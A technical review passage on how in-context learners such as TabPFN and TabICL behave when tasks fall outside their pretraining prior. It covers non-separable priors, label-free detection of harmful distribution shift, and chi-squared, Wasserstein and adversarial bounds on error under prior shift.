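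Two explanations remain, and the benchmark cannot separate them. The prior may give too little probability to exact arithmetic rules, in which case a perfect Bayes predictor would also answer approximately. Or the network may compute the posterior too coarsely; small transformers never became exact even when trained only on noiseless linear regression. Results with more rows narrow the possibilities slightly. Going from 128 to 2,048 rows raised TabPFN v2.5's exact answers from 39.5% to 62.0% on the random split, but only from 7.8% to 8.2% in extrapolation. If the prior gave the true rule a reasonable probability, an exact posterior should have concentrated on it and raised exact answers in both settings.

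Cheng and colleagues varied the range of each table but did not establish that the tables lie outside TabPFN's pretraining prior. A random sample of 102 rows from such a table would come entirely from the lowest four-fifths of the outputs about once in 8 billion draws, so the prompts are extremely unusual as random samples. But a different synthetic rule, with inputs that seldom take large values together, could produce a similar prompt quite easily.

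The prior of TabPFN-3, which the benchmark did not include, contains tasks that require prediction outside the range of the labelled data. Prior Labs show one illustrative example in which TabPFN-3 continues a curve that CatBoost, a tree-based method, does not, but the example uses special preprocessing and is not a benchmark. Success on such tasks would also differ from the earlier models' generalisation, because the developers added the tasks to the prior. Broadening the prior does not always help. Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested an earlier TabPFN variant whose prior contains causal models that change over time. Using this variant lowered accuracy on shifted data by an average of 1.4 percentage points across their 14 datasets.

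### Learning from the inputs of the query

The small regression experiments drew the inputs independently of the task, so the Bayes predictor could ignore the input distribution. Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks*, call a prior separable if the input distribution and the labeling rule are independent under it, and show that tabular priors generally are not separable. A random causal model generates both from the same graph, so the inputs carry information about the rule. Mixing several kinds of model, as the priors of TabPFN and TabICL do, also makes a prior non-separable if the kinds differ in both their inputs and their rules.

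The query's own inputs then become evidence about the task. Suppose two classes each form a round cluster, with many labelled points from class 0 and only a few from class 1, and the query lies far from both. The examples locate the centre of class 0 quite precisely, so that class is unlikely to have produced a point there. The centre of class 1 is still uncertain and could be nearer to the query, which makes class 1 more probable.

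For the general case, weight each candidate task by its posterior probability after the labelled examples. Let p(y | x) be the probability it gives to a label y at the query x, and p(x) the density it gives to the query's inputs. Seeing x multiplies the weight of each task by p(x), and the prediction becomes

E[p(y | x) p(x)] / E[p(x)] = E[p(y | x)] + Cov(p(y | x), p(x)) / E[p(x)].

The first term on the right is the prediction from the labelled examples alone, and the second is the correction for the query. For example, suppose there are two equally weighted tasks. One gives the label a probability of 0.9 and the query a density of 0.4, and the other gives 0.2 and 0.1. The label's probability is 0.55 from the examples alone and 0.76 after the update on the query. Under a separable prior the covariance is zero, so the correction is zero too.

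Kobialka and colleagues trained a TabICL network on a toy prior for which they could compute the exact prediction both with and without conditioning on the query. With two labelled examples, the network matched the prediction that conditions on the query. Comparing it with the other prediction made its error look about 95 times too large. An exact posterior is a useful reference only if it conditions on the same information as the network. The regression comparisons with small finite priors avoid this problem because their inputs were independent of the task.

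The correction disappears for typical queries once the posterior has concentrated on one task. A different cost remains if the prior excludes the true task. The KL divergence that determines where the posterior settles now has two parts:

KL(total) = KL(inputs) + KL(labels given inputs).

Only the label mismatch matters for prediction, but the posterior minimises the sum of the label and input mismatches. Suppose task A has a mismatch of 0.01 nats per row on the labels and 0.20 on the inputs, while task B has 0.10 and 0.05. B's total is smaller, at 0.15 against 0.21. After 100 rows the typical odds are therefore about 400 to 1 in favour of B, even though its label rule is much worse. A separable prior that allowed both label rules and both input distributions would also contain A's label rule combined with B's input distribution. The posterior would favour this combination because its total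 is 0.06.

Kobialka and colleagues prove that the loss in label accuracy can be arbitrarily large and that adding rows does not remove it. They do not know whether it occurs in TabPFN or TabICL on real tables. It is plausible that these models give up label accuracy to fit the inputs better, because a table with dozens of input columns and one label column has many more ways to misfit the inputs than the labels. The same link between the inputs and the labelling rule can also improve accuracy. When they trained a version of TabICL to use additional unlabelled rows, its accuracy rose by 0.4 to 1.1 percentage points on real classification datasets with 16 to 96 labelled rows.

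Non-separable priors also complicate the test for coherent continuations that Aswadi and colleagues' method relies on. Kobialka and colleagues show that even an exact Bayes predictor can drift when it samples labels for externally chosen inputs, because those inputs also update its posterior. Drift in a tabular network therefore does not necessarily mean that the network approximates the Bayes predictor badly. A change in the inputs alone can also alter the exact Bayes predictor for TabPFN's prior, so an error after such a change is not evidence against the Bayesian account in the way it was for the small regressors.

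### Detecting harmful shift

Users cannot compute a posterior to check whether a prediction is reliable, and the true labels often arrive too late to help. Nguyen and colleagues propose an alarm that needs no labels for the new data and responds to differences between the labelled rows and a batch of queries.

The method briefly retrains the network's output layers to stay correct on a small set of labelled "anchor" rows while reversing the network's original predictions on the new batch. These goals conflict when the batch resembles the anchor rows, so the error on those rows stays high. The error ends up lower when the batch lies elsewhere, because the output layers can then meet both goals. The method therefore raises an alarm when the anchor error is unusually low, meaning below the 5th percentile of the errors obtained by repeating the procedure on 50 batches known to be unshifted.

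Nguyen and colleagues tested it with TabPFN v2.5 and TabICL v2 on 14 classification datasets. Half were ordinary tables, and the rest were images or text that other networks had converted into columns. They counted a shift as harmful if accuracy fell by more than 4.8 percentage points, which put seven datasets in each group. The next table averages their published rates over each group and also includes two of the 15 existing methods they compared.

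| Method | Harmful shifts detected | False alarms on harmless shifts |
|---|---|---|
| new method, TabICL v2 | 95% | 43% |
| new method, TabPFN v2.5 | 77% | 53% |
| highest predicted probability | 95% | 55% |
| GradOrth, a gradient-based score | 76% | 36% |

Results vary widely around these averages. With TabPFN, the new method caught only 19% of the shifted batches in Camelyon17, a set of tumour images, where accuracy dropped by 9 points, but with TabICL it caught all of them. On a bank-marketing dataset with a harmless shift, it raised a false alarm almost every time with either network. Nguyen and colleagues say it has the best trade-off between detection and false alarms of the methods they tested. But on average its advantage is modest with TabICL, and with TabPFN, GradOrth detects harmful shifts about as well and raises fewer false alarms.

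False alarms on harmless shifts are hard to avoid in principle, because the signal responds to any movement of the inputs, while accuracy falls only if more of them land where the network makes mistakes. For batches with no shift, a theorem limits the false alarm rate to 5% plus 1/51, or about 7%. This guarantee does not cover the published rates, because the learning rate was chosen using data known to be shifted. With a fixed learning rate, average detection was similar and false alarms on unshifted batches stayed close to the limit. A second theorem shows that the anchor error is lower under sufficiently extreme shifts, but its condition did not hold on any of the ten benchmarks where it was estimated.

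The alarm also cannot detect when a whole table falls outside the pretraining prior. It compares queries with the table's own labelled rows, so it does not go off if both are equally unlike the training data. The spectral signature of Hill and colleagues comes closer to detecting this because it compares a prompt with prompts from the training distribution. For TabPFN, that comparison would require samples from a generator that only its developers have.

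## What theorems guarantee when the task prior changes

Several theorems from 2025 and 2026 bound in advance how much a network's error can grow when its tasks come from a new prior. Most assume that the network is accurate on average over its training prior, and they differ mainly in how they measure the distance between the two priors.

### The change-of-measure bound

Let π be the training prior and μ the test prior. For each task w, let e(w) be the network's excess error, which is its Bayes gap on that task alone. If r(w) = μ(w)/π(w) is the ratio of the two densities, then

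E_μ[e] = E_π[e · r] ≤ √E_π[e²] · √E_π[r²] = √E_π[e²] · √(1 + χ²(μ, π)).

The inequality follows from Cauchy–Schwarz. The chi-squared divergence χ²(μ, π) equals E_π[r²] − 1 and is zero when the priors are equal. The expected excess error under the test prior is therefore at most the root-mean-square excess error under the training prior, multiplied by a factor that depends only on the two priors.

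*Optimal In-context Adaptivity and Distributional Robustness of Transformers* (Ma, Wang and Samworth, 2025) uses a version of this bound that starts from the average of e, which training reduces. If all predictions lie between −R and R, e is at most 4R², and the bound becomes 2R√((1 + χ²) · E_π[e]). The square root makes the bound loose. With R = 1 and an average excess error of 0.0001, it allows an error of 0.02 even when the prior has not changed.

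If μ gives positive probability to tasks that have probability zero under π, the ratio r does not exist and the divergence is infinite by definition. Changing the definition would not give a guarantee, because training does not constrain e on those tasks. The factor therefore depends on the direction of the shift. When a model is trained on the whole sphere of weight vectors and tested on a 45° cap covering 0.7% of it, 1 + χ² is about 140 and the factor is about 12. Training on the cap and testing on the whole sphere makes the factor infinite. The factor is also infinite for any single fixed test task if the training prior is continuous, even when that task is in the middle of the support.

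Noise provides a partial way around this, because one can compare distributions of prompts instead of tasks. Suppose the training list has M tasks, one of which is u, and the test task w is not on the list. With standard normal inputs, noise variance σ² and k examples, 1 + χ² between the prompt distributions is at most

M · (1 − 2‖w − u‖²/σ²)^(−k/2),

provided that ‖w − u‖² is below σ²/2. With 64 tasks, a noise variance of 0.25, a squared distance of 0.05 and 16 examples, the factor is at most 62. But this only guarantees that the network stays close to the Bayes predictor for the list, which is wrong about w. It cannot explain why the models of Raventós and colleagues solved new tasks.

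### Rescaled Gaussian weights

Now suppose that the training weights are standard normal in d dimensions and the test weights are s times as large. The integral for E_π[r²] splits into d equal factors, which gives

1 + χ² = (1 / (s√(2 − s²)))ᵈ for s < √2.

When s ≥ √2, the squared ratio grows with the length of w at least as fast as the training density falls, so the integral diverges. The table gives values for 20 dimensions.

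| Scale s | 1 + χ² | Factor in the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3,900 | 62 |
| 1.2 | 8.6 | 2.9 |
| 1.3 | 640 | 25 |
| 1.4 | 10¹¹ | 340,000 |
| √2 or more | infinite | infinite |

The bound is informative at s = 1.2. If a network's predictions are proportional to the example outputs and its average excess error in training is 0.0006, its excess error at this scale would be 0.0009, and the bound is 0.0018. At s = 2 the bound is infinite and so gives no information, although the model of Garg and colleagues had only 0.04% of the zero predictor's error there. Every weight vector is in the support of both priors, so the infinite value does not come from a difference in support.

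A sharper inequality would not help much. Half of the weight vectors at scale 2 have a squared length above 77, but only about one training draw in 90 million does. Suppose a network predicts perfectly up to that length and outputs zero beyond it. Its normalised error on the training prior would be about 4 × 10⁻⁸, far below the real model's 0.0006, but at scale 2 it would have about 62% of the zero predictor's error. Any bound that uses only the average training error must also hold for this network, so it cannot guarantee a low error at scale 2.

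### Guarantees within a chi-squared ball

Ma and colleagues apply their bound to functions that have no fixed formula but a certain smoothness β, roughly the number of derivatives they have. The training prior π mixes several levels of smoothness. The test prior can be any distribution within a fixed chi-squared divergence κ of the part of π with smoothness β. With n examples and d inputs, the expected error is then at most

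C · n^(−2β/(2β + d)).

In five dimensions, ten times as many examples reduce this bound 2.8-fold for β = 2 and 4.1-fold for β = 4. The network adapts to smoothness, learning smoother functions faster without taking their smoothness as an input. If the function varies only along r directions, r replaces d in the exponent. Ma and colleagues also prove that if the ratio of the test prior to the corresponding part of π is bounded, no method can achieve a faster rate, even one designed for the test prior.

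The rate still holds after the shift because the Bayes predictor for the training prior learns every function in the support this quickly, including the improbable ones. Wakayama and Suzuki prove a related result for mixtures of task families, that uncertainty about the family falls exponentially with the number of examples. The shift therefore affects only the term for the network's distance from the Bayes predictor, which a larger network and more training can reduce.

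Under the theorem, the network and the training set should both grow with κ, but the required sizes are not specified. The theorem applies to softmax transformers with at least three layers when the functions are bounded and the noise is Gaussian. It also assumes that predictions are clipped to the range of the functions and that training finds the exact minimum of the loss on the training sample. Ma and colleagues list a change of support among the cases where further training may still be useful.

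In their experiment, a 24-layer GPT-2-style transformer received 30 examples of functions that varied along one direction in five dimensions. Some of the functions' random coefficients ranged from −1 to 1 in training and from 0 to 1 at test. The errors stayed close to those without the shift and fell as smoothness increased. Halving a coefficient's range this way doubles 1 + χ², so the theorem covers the shift. Ma and colleagues also plot errors for coefficients from 0 to 2 and from 1 to 2, where the divergence is infinite and the theorem does not apply.

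*Can pretrained Transformers deliver semiparametrically efficient inference?* (Yan, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies a transformer that reads a dataset and estimates a property of the population behind it, such as the average effect of a treatment, together with the estimate's uncertainty. If the test populations are drawn from a distribution within a chi-squared ball around the training prior, slightly more than K² training datasets are enough for optimal accuracy, up to logarithmic factors, where K measures the complexity of the prior. For one fixed population, where the divergence from the prior is infinite, the sufficient number rises to exp(CK² log N), where N is the size of each dataset and C is a constant. With K = 5, N = 1,000 and C = 1, that is 10⁷⁵ training datasets.

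These requirements are for the worst case. Yan and colleagues tested their transformer on a benchmark built from the records of 747 children, which the training simulator had not generated. Its mean error in estimating the average treatment effect was 0.055, compared with 0.069 for the best competing method.

### Wasserstein distance between task distributions

Chi-squared divergence ignores how far apart two tasks are, so a test task just outside the support counts as much as a remote one. Wasserstein distance takes this into account and stays finite outside the support. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Framework for In-Context Learning with Causal and Masked Language Models*, measure the cost of turning one task into another by the Wasserstein distance between their input-output pairs. The distance W between two priors is the lowest average cost of turning the tasks of one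 into those of the other. For a fixed network, the expected losses under the two priors then differ by at most

a(b + √2 max(1, b)) · W,

where a limits how steeply the loss can change and b how steeply the network's prediction can change with the examples and the query. By contrast, the Wasserstein bound of Wakayama and Suzuki described earlier concerns shifted inputs with the task prior unchanged.

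The theorem requires bounded inputs and outputs and a transformer without position encodings. Liu and colleagues prove that b is finite for softmax attention with fixed weights. Their proof multiplies one constant per layer, so their upper bound on b can grow exponentially with depth.

Doubling the weights in the standard 20-dimensional problem shows how loose such a bound can be. W is then about 3.5. Clipping the outputs to ±30 to satisfy the assumptions makes a equal to 120 for squared error, and b must be at least about 5.6 for any network that predicts correctly for queries of ordinary length. The bound on the change in squared error is therefore at least about 5,700, while always predicting zero gives an error of 80. This bound is finite at scale 2, unlike the chi-squared bound, but no more useful.

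When the number of examples k is limited, the bound has further terms, including one proportional to k^(−1/(d + 1)). In 20 dimensions, halving that term takes about two million times as many examples, though the rate improves if the data lie near a low-dimensional surface. The experiments compare two kinds of transformer on the function families of Garg and colleagues. The only altered prompts have noisy outputs, so the experiments do not test the shift result.

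### Adversarial shifts and model capacity

Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026), in *Bigger Is Safer*, ask how bad the error can get if an adversary picks the worst test prior within a Wasserstein distance ρ of an expected one. This approach is called distributionally robust optimisation. For one layer of linear attention and Gaussian tasks, they bound the worst-case error by

expected error + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + a term of order 1/N,

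where m is the dimension of each attention head and N the number of examples. They conclude that the tolerated shift grows with √m, so that heads four times as large would withstand twice the shift.

The argument does not establish this link to capacity. It assumes that the trained layer computes exact ridge regression, which a single linear attention layer cannot do. A layer that did would make the same predictions at every head dimension m, so its robustness could not depend on m. The paper's formula for the sensitivity of the predictions contains no m. The factor √(d/m) enters the proof later, as a scaling assumption.

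Zhang and colleagues report that the bound held in all 189 settings they checked, but for these checks they simulated ridge regression instead of training transformers. In another synthetic experiment, the tolerated shift grew roughly as m^0.45.

They also tested 21 language models with up to 7 billion parameters on classification prompts in which some example labels were flipped. Within the Qwen2.5-Instruct family, models with 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters tolerated flipped-label shares of 0.44, 0.51, 0.59 and 0.47 when given eight examples, so larger models were not consistently more robust. Flipping labels makes a prompt contradict itself, which is different from drawing its task from a new prior.

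### Which solution training selects

Results derived from the trained solution are more informative outside the support of the training prior. In *Pretrain-Test Task Alignment Governs Generalization in In-Context Learning*, Letey, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2025) derive the exact high-dimensional error of linear attention for any mismatch between the covariances of the training and test tasks. They use it to measure how useful information about the training tasks is at test time, and this measure also predicts the performance of nonlinear transformers. More diverse training tasks can raise or lower the error, depending on how well the two sets of tasks align. The subspace theorems of Kwon and colleagues also rely on a known trained matrix.

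Knowing even one property of the solution can be more informative than a divergence bound. If a network's predictions are proportional to the example outputs, multiplying the task weights by s multiplies its squared error on noise-free prompts by exactly s². The GPT-2-style model had an error of 0.0006 at scale 1, so this rule predicts 0.0024 at scale 2. The measured error was 0.0016.

Low training loss does not guarantee this property, since the network that outputs zero for long weight vectors has almost no training loss but lacks it. The final normalisation in GPT-2-style models also prevents exact proportionality at all scales. To explain successful extrapolation, a theory would therefore have to show that training from the usual starting weights reaches a nearly proportional solution, rather than one of the many others that agree with it on typical training prompts. It would also have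 to predict where the proportionality ends, why the same network fails when its inputs shrink to a third of their size, and why models trained on caps generalise to the whole sphere only when the caps reach about 120°.

The complexity trade-offs of Carroll and colleagues and of Wurgaft and colleagues are a step toward deriving a network's answers to arbitrary prompts, but they only compare two predictors chosen in advance. Yan and colleagues prove that, for a fixed population, a guarantee covering every network with nearly minimal training loss requires exponentially many training datasets. A theorem covering only the networks that training finds might need far fewer.
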